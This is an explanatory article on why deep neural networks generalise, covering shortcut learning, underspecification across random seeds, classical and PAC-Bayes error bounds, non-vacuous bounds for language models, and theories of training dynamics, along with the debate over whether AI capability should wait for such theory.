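# Must a theory of why deep learning generalises come before more capable AI?

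## What generalisation is, and three claims about the need for theory

In machine learning, generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Deep neural networks, the models behind today's image classifiers and chatbots, generalise remarkably well, but there is no accepted theory of why. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) lists this as one of the central open questions in learning theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, predict that the question will be answered, but concede that theory plays little part in the field's daily practice. Engineers build the systems largely by trial and error. People disagree about whether engineers should build more capable systems before anyone can explain the present ones, and they often mean different things by "theory" and "need".

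### Learning from photographs

Take a classifier that receives a photograph and returns "cow" or "no cow". Inside, it is a long formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters: millions of them in an image classifier, far more in a large language model. Training starts from random values. The computer runs a batch of labelled photographs through the formula and works out the loss, a single number that is high when the answers are bad. Calculus then gives the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the training program moves every parameter a small step the opposite way:

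θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, and η for the size of the step. Gradient descent consists of thousands of such steps. Nobody writes down a rule about horns or hooves. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing in the process is hidden, since a researcher can record every parameter at every step. But the data, architecture and update rule interact in ways that are too complex to analyse.

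A classifier's training error is the share of training photographs that it gets wrong once trained. Its owner cares more about the population risk, which is the expected error over the whole distribution the photographs come from, such as every picture that visitors to a group of farms might take. This is written R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where ℓ is the penalty for answering f(x) when photograph x has true label y, and E is the average over the distribution. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the training error. A program that stored each training photograph with its label, and guessed on everything else, would have a training error of zero. If half of all the photographs show cows, its population risk would be one half.

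Nobody can observe the population risk directly, so engineers estimate it with a test set of photographs from the same source that were held out of training. According to *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the free online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, about 10,000 such photographs are enough to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. A classifier that errs on 1% of its training photographs and 4% of the held-out ones has a generalisation gap of roughly three percentage points.

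The data alone give no reason to expect the gap to be small. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate this with the whole numbers from 0 to 18 and arithmetic that wraps round at 19. An unknown function f sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) that fit these three observations, and they divide exactly evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would say f(0) = 0, using the rule f(x) = x, but the rule f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits the observations just as well and gives f(0) = 9.

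The first rule belongs to a small, tidy family, the 361 straight-line rules in this arithmetic, but that is no reason to prefer it, because Ebtekar and colleagues construct a family of 361 cubics that contains the odd rule. Knowing which kinds of rule worked on earlier problems doesn't settle the choice either, because working out which kinds tend to succeed is itself a learning problem, open to the same objection. A learner therefore needs a preference, from outside the data, for some of the solutions that fit the data over others. Researchers call this preference inductive bias. In a neural network it comes from the architecture, the random starting values, the update rule and many smaller choices, most of which engineers made for other reasons.

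Deep learning depends heavily on inductive bias because modern networks are overparameterised. They have more adjustable parameters than they need to memorise the training data, and can fit even randomly assigned labels. By the standards of traditional statistics, such a model should fail on new data. Andrea Montanari, a statistician at Stanford, told Communications of the ACM that a huge surface of parameter settings fits the training data perfectly, and that training settles on a point of that surface near where it began. The points it reaches, he said, have "a special simplicity". A theory would largely have to explain what that simplicity consists of and why gradient descent arrives at it.

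### New photographs, and new kinds of photograph

So far the new photographs have come from the same farms as the old ones, but in use they often come from elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* illustrates it with a cat-and-dog classifier that learns from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. Population risk is defined for one distribution, so a good score on that distribution does not guarantee a good score on another. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University, told safety engineers in a talk that learning theory offers statistical guarantees only for inputs from the training distribution (Dietterich, 2025). He was contrasting machine learning with fields that start from an acceptable rate of deaths per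 hour and design towards it.

Suppose now that every cow in the training set stands on grass, and that none of the other pictures shows any grass. A model could then classify every photograph correctly by either the shape of the animal or the presence of grass. Both rules would also pass the test on held-out photographs, because those come from the same farms. Ten times as many photographs from those farms would not distinguish the rules, but a photograph of a cow on a beach would. This is an example of underspecification, in which many different solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

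*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) includes the cow on the beach among several real failures of image classifiers. It also demonstrates the problem with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes, which showed that it had been sorting by location. Because of how it treats position, a convolutional network, the standard design for images, could not have taken this shortcut. Its different inductive bias would have led it to learn a different rule from the same pictures.

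Some of these failures come from bad data. If grass is the best clue in the training set, any good learner will use it, and every retrained copy will share the defect. But copies trained on the same data can also fail to different degrees, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large public set of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting values and other chance elements of training. On ordinary held-out photographs, all 50 scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs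 was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated ones.

The size of the effect depends on the shift. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points for pictures with altered brightness. For a separate set of pictures showing everyday objects in unusual settings, it was about twice the standard deviation for comparable ordinary photographs. A larger classifier trained on far more data scored better throughout, but its copies' scores still diverged on some of the corrupted images.

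Language models raise a harder version of the problem, because an engineer can know a model's population risk exactly and still not know what it would do with an unfamiliar prompt. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small language model on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. These strings obey two rules. They contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a comes after a b. The researchers then gave the model openings such as "abaa", which break the second rule and so never occur in training, and checked whether it would still follow the first. It did so 43.7% of the time. Two further models, one trained with helpful extra examples and the other with poisoned ones, reached the same minimal test loss but followed the first rule at very different rates.

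Scale may reduce the problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel's *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compared language models that differed only in their seed and found that the larger ones became more alike again late in training, while the smaller ones never did. The models agreed least on infrequent words, though, and agreement would be most useful on unfamiliar inputs. Models that behave alike may also differ internally. In *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), copies of one small language model went through much the same stages in learning to handle ambiguous words, but the components that mattered most for the task were in different layers in different copies.

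### What people mean by a theory of generalisation

The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reasonably describes deep learning theory as a family of partly overlapping programmes. Three kinds of result from these programmes matter to an engineer who has a cow classifier to ship, and each helps answer a different question.

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits the generalisation gap with a stated probability. In the classical form, the gap is smaller than some α with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit α grows with the flexibility of the family of models and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training photographs. The engineer could use such a bound to limit how far the error on further farm photographs might exceed the training error. A bound is vacuous when it allows every possible error rate, and classical bounds for large networks generally are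 vacuous. Newer bounds are tighter. Li and Xu (2026), for example, report bounds in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* that are orders of magnitude tighter than those from several earlier approaches. Even a tight bound of this kind would not cover beach photographs.

Simon and colleagues want a theory closer to physics, which they call learning mechanics. They would give up worst-case guarantees for accurate predictions of average quantities, such as the loss that a network of a given size will reach or the step size that will suit a wider one. An engineer could use the theory to estimate, before paying for a training run, how much doubling the number of photographs or the width of the network would help. But an average over many networks or many inputs would not show whether this particular classifier relies on grass.

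To predict a failure without test photographs, the engineer needs an account of the mechanism. Mechanistic interpretability seeks one by studying the features and algorithms inside a trained network. If researchers could trace the answer "cow" to a detector for green texture, they could predict that the network would fail on a cow on a beach. Simon and colleagues compare this work to biology and their own to physics, and consider interpretability still largely qualitative.

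A held-out test is none of these. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, then at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM that the score from such a test is precise but "essentially silent" as an explanation.

Keeping the three apart also somewhat eases the dispute over whether a theory already exists. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that long-standing frameworks for generalisation bounds already account for the supposedly strange behaviour of large networks, because a flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions should generalise. Ebtekar and colleagues reply, in effect, that somebody still has to justify the preference. Even if Wilson is entirely right about why networks do well on data like their training data, the engineer would still not know how this network handles a beach.

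### Need it for what?

Three claims about the need for theory travel together in this debate.

The capability claim is that theory is needed to make AI more capable. On this view, trial and error will stop producing improvements or become too expensive, and further progress will require understanding why deep learning generalises.

The reliability claim is that engineers need theory to make AI dependable, especially in untested conditions. It concerns what they can justifiably trust a system to do, not how powerful they can make it.

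The waiting claim is that capability growth should therefore wait for theory. Unlike the other two claims, it is about what people ought to do.

Someone can accept the capability claim and reject the reliability claim. A researcher might think that the next large advance needs a better theory of training, but that ordinary testing and monitoring will make any given product safe enough for its purpose. The reverse view is more common, that scale and tinkering will keep producing stronger systems, which makes the lack of theory dangerous.

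Someone can believe that dependable AI requires theory and still want capability work to continue, perhaps because the theory will come sooner with more capable systems to study, or because a better response is to keep undependable systems out of places where they could do serious harm. The case for waiting also requires that the harm from going ahead would outweigh the drawbacks of delay, and that a delay would produce the theory.

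The capability claim has few defenders in its strong form, though *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) offers a mild version, that clearer understanding can inspire better models. The reliability claim has many defenders. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today’s AI systems?* (2023) summarises the case made by Mikhail Belkin, a theorist at the University of California, San Diego. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls understanding necessary for alignment, that is, for getting AI systems to try to do what people want. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) draws the parallel with steam engines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment group, comes closest to the waiting claim. It spent years on mathematical theory, then turned to influencing policy because it thought too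 little time remained to develop the theory, as the researcher Vanessa Kosoy recounts in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*.

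## Error bounds: why the classical ones failed and what replaced them

The reliability claim would be much weaker if an engineer could prove, before shipping a cow classifier, that its error on new photographs will stay below a tolerable level. Statistical learning theory has supplied theorems that give such guarantees since 1971. The classical bounds are useful for small models but vacuous for deep networks. Newer bounds are informative for some large networks, including language models, but they are higher than the error engineers measure, usually by a wide margin.

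### Bounds for a whole family of models

If somebody chooses a classifier before looking at any photographs, its error rate on n random photographs will be close to its population risk, for the same reason that about half of many coin tosses come up heads. This argument fails for a trained classifier, because training selects it for doing well on the same photographs used to measure its error. If a million people each guess the results of twenty coin tosses, at least one of them will probably get all twenty right, but that is no reason to trust that person's guess about the next toss.

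The classical remedy is to prove that training error and population risk are close for every model in the family at once. It then no longer matters which one training selects. Theorists call this uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

|R(h) − R̂(h)| ≤ ε for every model h in the family,

where R(h) is the population risk of h and R̂(h) is its training error. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain, a family has this property for every possible data distribution only if its capacity is finite, and the guarantee is tighter when the capacity is lower. Capacity measures how freely the models in a family can fit arbitrary labels.

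The usual measure of capacity for a family of yes-or-no classifiers is its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the example of a shopper who judges mangoes by colour and softness. Each mango is a point in a square, and the shopper draws a straight line with the good mangoes on one side. Straight lines can label three mangoes in all eight possible ways if the points are not in a row, but they cannot label any four in all sixteen ways, so their VC dimension is 3. For a VC dimension of d and n training examples, the bound adds a term of order √(d log n / n) to the training error. With 10,000 mangoes, this term is about five percentage points, leaving out a constant factor.

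A neural network's VC dimension rises with its number of weights. If the VC dimension is ten million and the network is trained on a million photographs, the classical bound adds about 12, or 1,200 percentage points, to the training error. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the bound is vacuous.

Rademacher complexity is a finer measure, because it depends on the actual photographs. Toss a coin for each photograph to give it a label of +1 or −1, and find the model in the family that agrees best with the tosses. The Rademacher complexity is the agreement that the best model reaches on average:

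ℛ = E_σ[ max_h (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

Here σᵢ is the toss for photograph xᵢ. An ℛ near 0 means that no model in the family can fit the random tosses, and an ℛ of 1 means that some model matches any sequence of them. The population risk is then at most the training error plus 2ℛ plus 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). For a million photographs and δ = 0.05, the last term is under half a percentage point, so how close the bound is to the training error depends almost entirely on ℛ.

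Both measures favour simple families, but they limit only the gap. If no straight line separates good mangoes from bad, a small gap means only that the shopper will misjudge new mangoes about as often as old ones. Choosing a family that is rich enough takes knowledge of the task, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that people tend to use machine learning where they lack such knowledge.

### Networks that memorised random labels

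Theorists already knew that large networks could in principle represent almost any labelling. Many hoped that ordinary training, with its usual safeguards against overfitting, would never reach solutions that fit arbitrary labels, so an error bound would have to cover only a much smaller family of functions. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested this by replacing the labels in standard image datasets with random ones and then training as usual.

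One dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. The researchers trained a small version of Inception, an image network, with about 1.6 million parameters. With the true labels, it classified every training picture correctly and 86% to 89% of the test pictures, depending on the settings. With random labels and no retuning, it again classified every training picture correctly, and training took only slightly longer. Its test accuracy was then 9.8%, about what guessing would give.

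After training on random labels for ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 classes, a full-size Inception network gave the assigned label as its first choice for 95.2% of the pictures. Networks also fitted CIFAR-10 labels when the researchers replaced the pictures with noise. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the rest.

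The usual explanation for good generalisation had been regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights, and data augmentation adds cropped or recoloured copies of the training pictures. These techniques did help. With neither of them, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% to 86%. On ImageNet, according to the 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, switching off all the regularisers lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points to 59.8%. Guessing would have given 0.1%, and restoring data augmentation alone raised accuracy to 73%.

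Regularisers did not reliably prevent memorisation either. The ImageNet network still fitted about 90% of the random labels with regularisers switched on. The one exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay. Regularisation seems to help networks that already generalise without it.

The experiment shows that a measure that depends only on the family of models cannot give a tight bound for the true labels, because it has the same value whether the labels are true or random. With random labels, the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 was about 90 percentage points, so any valid bound based on such a measure must be at least 90 points for the true labels too, where the gap was 11 to 14. Measures that also take account of the training procedure have the same problem if they ignore the labels. Zhang and colleagues conclude that uniform stability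 fails for this reason. It measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model, in the worst case over all data.

The problem also arises in smaller networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n inputs with d numbers each. For the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, about 103,000 weights would be enough.

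### Looking only at the networks that training finds

Many theorists responded by restricting the family to networks like those that training produces, usually by limiting the size of the weights. Early evidence suggested that size was a poor guide to generalisation. Zhang's group also fitted handwritten digits with a linear method in which gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest norm, or overall size of the weights. Preprocessing the images cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6% but raised the norm from about 220 to 390.

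Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found a more serious problem, which is that error bounds can grow with more training data even as the test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits, one example at a time, with increasing numbers of examples, m. The test error fell roughly as m^−0.43, but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. These bounds depend on quantities like the distance between the weights and their starting values, which increased with m. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

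The two researchers then constructed cases where no restriction of the family, however clever, lets uniform convergence yield a useful bound. In the simplest, each input has two parts. A short part, x₁, carries the signal and equals 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. A long part, x₂, is random noise in far more than m dimensions, with a squared length of about 32. The classifier outputs the sign of w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂. After one step of gradient descent from zero, w₁ = 2mu, and w₂ is the sum of all m training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

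On a new input with label +1, the signal contributes 2mu·2u = 4. The noise contributes almost nothing, because in so many dimensions a new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to all those in the training set. The classifier is therefore right almost every time. On a training input with label +1, the noise adds about 32, because that input's own noise vector is part of w₂. If we reverse the sign of every noise vector in the training set and leave the signals and labels alone, the noise contributes about −32, the total is about −28, and the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong.

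The reversed data set is exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. Uniform convergence requires every classifier in the family to have an error close to its population risk on nearly every data set. A theorist may exclude a small fraction δ of the data sets, but must exclude the same ones for all classifiers, and each classifier has a different reversed set. So the bound fails even for the narrowest useful family, the classifiers that training produces. The bound is at least 1 − ε even when all of them have a population risk below ε.

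Nagarajan and Kolter observed the same effect in a real network. A two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. It did well on new points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, the network misclassified all the moved points.

These constructions do not show that uniform convergence fails for every practical network. Nagarajan and Kolter say that it may still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation, and they only conjecture that deep networks in general are simple on a large scale and irregular on a fine one. Deleting w₂ from their linear example leaves a classifier with very few parameters, a low error and a tight guarantee, but the guarantee applies to this stripped classifier and not to the one that training produced. Many of the more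 successful bounds for deep networks involve a similar substitution.

### Counting bits

A different kind of theorem gives each model its own error bound, which is looser the more complex that model is, however large the family. The simplest version measures complexity by the size of the file that stores the model.

Before looking at the data, choose a way of storing models as files such that no file is the beginning of another. Let K be the number of bits in the file for model h. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the training error is misleadingly low by t or more:

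P(R(h) ≥ R̂(h) + t) ≤ e^(−2nt²)

Now divide the permitted probability of failure, δ, among all the models, and give a model with a K-bit file the share δ·2^(−K). Models with short files get large shares. The shares add up to at most δ, because the sum of 2^(−K) over such a set of files never exceeds 1. Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solving for t gives

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

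With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all the models at once, including whichever one training selects. The number of models in the family does not appear in the bound.

With a million training photographs and δ = 0.05, a cow classifier that fits into 80,000 bits (10 kilobytes) has K ln 2 ≈ 55,452, and the square root is 0.167. If it errs on 2% of the training photographs, its population risk is at most about 19%. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters takes up 320 million bits, and the square root is about 10.5, so the bound is vacuous. To bring the added term below 100 percentage points, an engineer would have to compress the network to under 2.9 million bits, or 0.29 bits per parameter. To reduce it to one percentage point, the engineer would have to compress the network to about 284 bits, or 36 bytes. A held-out test reaches that precision with 10,000 photographs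 and a classifier of any size.

The bound passes the test that the classical measures failed. A random label from ten classes carries about 3.3 bits, so a network that has memorised n of them needs a file of at least roughly 3.3n bits, which makes the added term greater than 1 for any n. True labels follow a pattern, so much shorter files may be possible.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds generalise the description-length bound. They replace the file lengths with a prior, P, which is a probability distribution over models that the theorist chooses before seeing the data. They also replace the single trained model with a second distribution, Q, which may depend on the data. KL(Q‖P), a standard measure of how far Q is from P, replaces K ln 2, and the bound applies to the average error of models drawn from Q. If a network works equally well when its weights are nudged,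 Q can spread over all the nudged versions. This can make the bound much tighter, because it no longer has to count the bits needed to specify each weight exactly. When Q is a single model and P gives it probability 2^(−K), the result is essentially the description-length bound again.

Wilson corrects several misunderstandings about these bounds. They don't require a true prior, since a bad prior only loosens the bound, and they can be fairly tight. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and others, which guarantees with at least 95% confidence that a network with millions of parameters misclassifies no more than 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images. The networks in Zhang's experiments had test errors of 11% or more, so the bound is within the range of errors measured in practice.

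### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Guessing at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.6 bits per token, so a bound above that is vacuous.

The description-length bound assumes independent data points and a loss with a maximum, so it does not apply directly to language models. Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, and −log₂ p has no upper limit. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the dependence between tokens by treating each document as one data point. They capped the loss by mixing a little random guessing into the model's predictions.

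When each document counts as one data point, a model has far more parameters than data points, so the researchers also needed extreme compression. They trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, but let the weights vary only within a small, random set of directions. For the 124-million-parameter version, they could then guarantee a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token and that the model's first choice of token is wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for guessing.

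These were the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models, but the compressed model was poor. It scored 10.53 bits on held-out text, where an ordinarily trained GPT-2 of the same size scored 4.35, and it often produced ungrammatical sentences. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous, so the theorem gives a useful guarantee only for a model too poor to use in practice. The bounds do depend on real structure in the data. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on first-choice errors became vacuous. Larger models, up to 849 million parameters, had slightly better bounds on the loss than the smallest.

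*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) used single tokens as data points instead of documents, which are far fewer. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues tightened that approach in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) and applied it to Pythia, a family of openly available models. They assume about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes best use of a given computing budget. A model stored at 3 bits per parameter then takes up only 0.15 bits per training token. In their worked example, the bound adds about 2.6 bits per token to a training loss of about 2.9.

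The improved bound covers less. It limits the expected loss when only the next token is redrawn and the preceding text stays exactly as it was in the training data. It does not limit the loss on a new document, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from new tokens to new documents still needs an explanation. Their bound also applies to a version of the model with rounded weights and some random guessing mixed in, though the rounding does much less damage than the compression in the earlier work.

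A more recent attempt, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), measures complexity through a dictionary of features active inside the model. With 200,000 calibration samples, its bounds are non-vacuous for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, a small Google model. With 32,000 samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small rises to 20.1 bits, which is vacuous. The table gives all figures in bits per token. The first row reports measured loss on held-out text, and the other rows report training or calibration loss.

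| Source | Model | Measured loss | Guaranteed loss | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10.5 | 12.1 | 15.6 |
| Finzi and colleagues | Worked example, next token only | 2.9 | 5.5 | 15.6 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | GPT-2 Small | 7.4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension* | Gemma-2B | 6.4 | 13.6 | 18.0 |

The guarantees are weak in practice. A gap of 2.6 bits means that the probability assigned to the correct token could be about six times lower, on a geometric average, than in training. But Finzi and colleagues report that the actual generalisation gaps in this kind of training are extremely small. Average loss on ordinary text is also not a close measure of what chatbot users care about. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has since extended non-vacuous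 bounds to a later stage of training, in which a model is rewarded for answers that a program can check.

### Measuring features and training paths

File size is a crude measure of complexity, because it takes no account of what the weights do. Li and Xu instead look at the features, the numbers that each layer of a network computes from its inputs. Their "Riemannian dimension" leads to a bound which, in simplified form, is

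gap ≲ √( (1/n) Σ_l (d_l + d_(l−1)) · d_eff(l−1) )

where d_l is the width of layer l and d_eff is the effective dimension of the features entering it. The effective dimension is a smoothed count of the directions in which those features vary appreciably. A layer may have 1,000 units whose outputs nearly all rise and fall together, and its effective dimension is then small.

For a network with five layers of 1,000 units each, 1,000 input features and a million training examples, the right-hand side of the bound is about 3.2, which is vacuous, if the features at every layer use all 1,000 directions, and about 0.32 if they use ten. These figures ignore constant factors, which could easily cancel this improvement. In Li and Xu's experiments, the measure fell during training and was lower for larger networks, as the real generalisation gap often is. In one image network trained on CIFAR-10, most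 layers had an effective dimension close to zero.

The approach belongs to the PAC-Bayes tradition and penalises a model more when less prior probability lies in a small region around it, whereas the description-length bound counts only the probability of that exact model. It also avoids the single worst-case allowance that Nagarajan and Kolter criticised. But the theory covers only fully connected networks, and its unconditional version depends partly on how the features vary over the whole population, which nobody can observe. A second version uses only the training data but needs an extra condition, and Li and Xu describe deriving that condition from natural properties of the features as a substantive open problem. For now, the measure is more convincing as a description of what trained networks have in common than as a guarantee of how well any particular network will generalise.

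Other researchers study the path that the weights take during training. They consider only the region of parameter space that one training run visits. Because this region depends on the data, it is much smaller than the set of all networks that training might produce from all possible data sets. They measure complexity by the path's shape, for example its fractal dimension, which is low when the path fills little of the space around it. The early bounds also contained a term for how strongly the region depends on the training set. Later versions replace this term with an assumption that swapping one example would not change the region much. This assumption must be justified separately for each training method. The path exists only after a run, so engineers cannot use the measure to predict before training which design will generalise.

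### Whether any of this is still mysterious

Wilson thinks the theoretical crisis after 2016 was largely unnecessary. The experiments with random labels refuted measures that penalise a family of models for being able to fit noise, but the older PAC-Bayes and description-length bounds impose no such penalty. These bounds also supply a formal sense in which huge networks are simple, which Zhang's group had said was missing. The networks count as simple because their files compress well.

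Wilson reproduces the behaviour with a polynomial of order 150 to show that it is not peculiar to neural networks. The loss combines the error on the data with a penalty on the coefficients that is heavier for higher powers of x. The fitted polynomial is a simple curve when the data has a simple pattern, because using the high powers more would raise the loss, but it still uses them to fit pure noise perfectly. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, also fits CIFAR-10 with partly random labels and still does reasonably well on the test images. Wilson gives a similar explanation for double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as models grow.

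This argument shows that good generalisation by overparameterised networks does not contradict learning theory as a whole. But the polynomial differs from a neural network in one important respect. Its loss explicitly includes a preference for low powers, whereas trained image classifiers turn out to be compressible even though nobody wrote a preference for short files into their loss.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a related objection. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the simplicity of a family of models with good generalisation. Many newer accounts instead use "simplicity" for some property of the individual trained model, such as small weights. Using the word this way implies a connection with generalisation that nobody has proved. The objection is strong against small weights, given the digit experiment in which the norm nearly doubled and the error halved. It is weaker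 against file size, which a theorem does connect with generalisation. But that theorem gives better bounds to models that are short in a format chosen beforehand, and any model is short in some format. The theorem does not explain why ordinary formats suit networks trained on real photographs, which depends on the photographs and the training.

A model that is simple in this sense can also still rely on a shortcut. If a grass detector fits into a smaller file than a cow detector and does equally well on the farm photographs, it gets the tighter bound.

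The bounds can be computed only after training, because they require a trained network to compress. They can certify that the network is simple, but they don't explain why training produced a simple network rather than one of the many others that fit the data. Researchers who derive the bounds largely agree. Lotfi and colleagues say the mechanism that makes larger models more compressible is unclear, and Finzi and colleagues write that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low".

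Wilson also leaves the question open but suggests a partial answer. As a network grows, simple solutions may make up a far larger share of the parameter settings that fit the data, so almost any method of finding a good fit would find one. In support, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew parameters at random until some fit the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. If that holds for large models, the preference for simplicity comes mostly from the architecture and the data, and the training procedure matters less than many theorists thought.

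## Theories of the training process

Error bounds describe networks that have already been trained. Other theorists study training itself. They write equations for how a network changes with each step, solve them in simplified cases and compare the solutions with experiments. This work explains why some networks learn certain patterns before others, and it has made large models cheaper to tune. Engineers cannot yet use it to find out what a particular network has learned.

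Simon and colleagues make the fullest case for this programme in a paper published in April 2026 and revised in November. They point to five kinds of evidence that learning mechanics is emerging. Theorists can solve the training equations exactly for some simplified networks. Networks become easier to analyse in the limit of infinite size. Some overall measurements of training follow simple laws, including the scaling laws that relate a model's loss to its size and data. Theorists have worked out how several hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, depend on one another. Finally, very different networks often end up alike.

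One of the simple laws concerns sharpness, the strongest curvature of the loss surface at the current parameter settings. On a bowl-shaped loss ½λx² with curvature λ, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η (200 for a step size of 0.01), this factor is below −1, and x overshoots the bottom of the bowl by more each time. Researchers trained several image networks on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set for every step, and saw the sharpness climb to about 2/η and stay there. Theorists have since explained that it stays there because the oscillations caused by overshooting push the parameters towards flatter regions. Nobody has a quantitative explanation of why sharpness climbs in realistic networks.

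Simon and colleagues give the example of image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures. If many networks end up alike in this way, a theory may be able to ignore most of their details. But the degree of similarity depends on how researchers measure it.

Error bounds hold for any distribution of data, which is partly why they are so loose. Learning mechanics instead makes assumptions about the data and predicts an average, such as the test error over many random training sets. Researchers can check that number against an experiment and soon find out if the theory is wrong. But the average doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. A predicted error of 4% could mean that a cow classifier makes scattered mistakes, or that it misses every white cow in a test set where 4% of the photographs show one.

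### Strong patterns first

A deep linear network is a neural network without nonlinear steps, so each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The whole network can compute only what a single matrix could. Its training is still nonlinear because the weights of different layers multiply one another.

In 2014, Andrew Saxe and others solved the training equations for such networks, assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and starting weights aligned with the task. The task then separates into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its strength, s, measures how closely the two go together in the training data. In a two-layer network, each mode behaves like a chain of two weights, a and b, whose product u = ab should reach s. The loss is ½(s − ab)². With very small steps, and time measured in units of a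 constant that depends on the step size, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab)

If a and b start out equal, their product follows

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so a strong pattern takes off much sooner than a weak one. Solving the equation from a starting value u₀ gives the time at which u reaches half of s:

t = (1/2s) · ln(s/u₀ − 1)

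For u₀ = 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 4 at t = 1.04, when a pattern of strength 1 has reached less than 1% of its final value. The network half learns the pattern of strength 1 at t = 3.45 and a pattern of strength 0.1 at about t = 23.

The network learns patterns in this order because it has more than one layer. In a network with one layer, the equation is du/dt = s − u, where s is a pattern's strength and u is how much of it the network has learned, so every pattern is half learned at about t = 0.69, whatever its strength.

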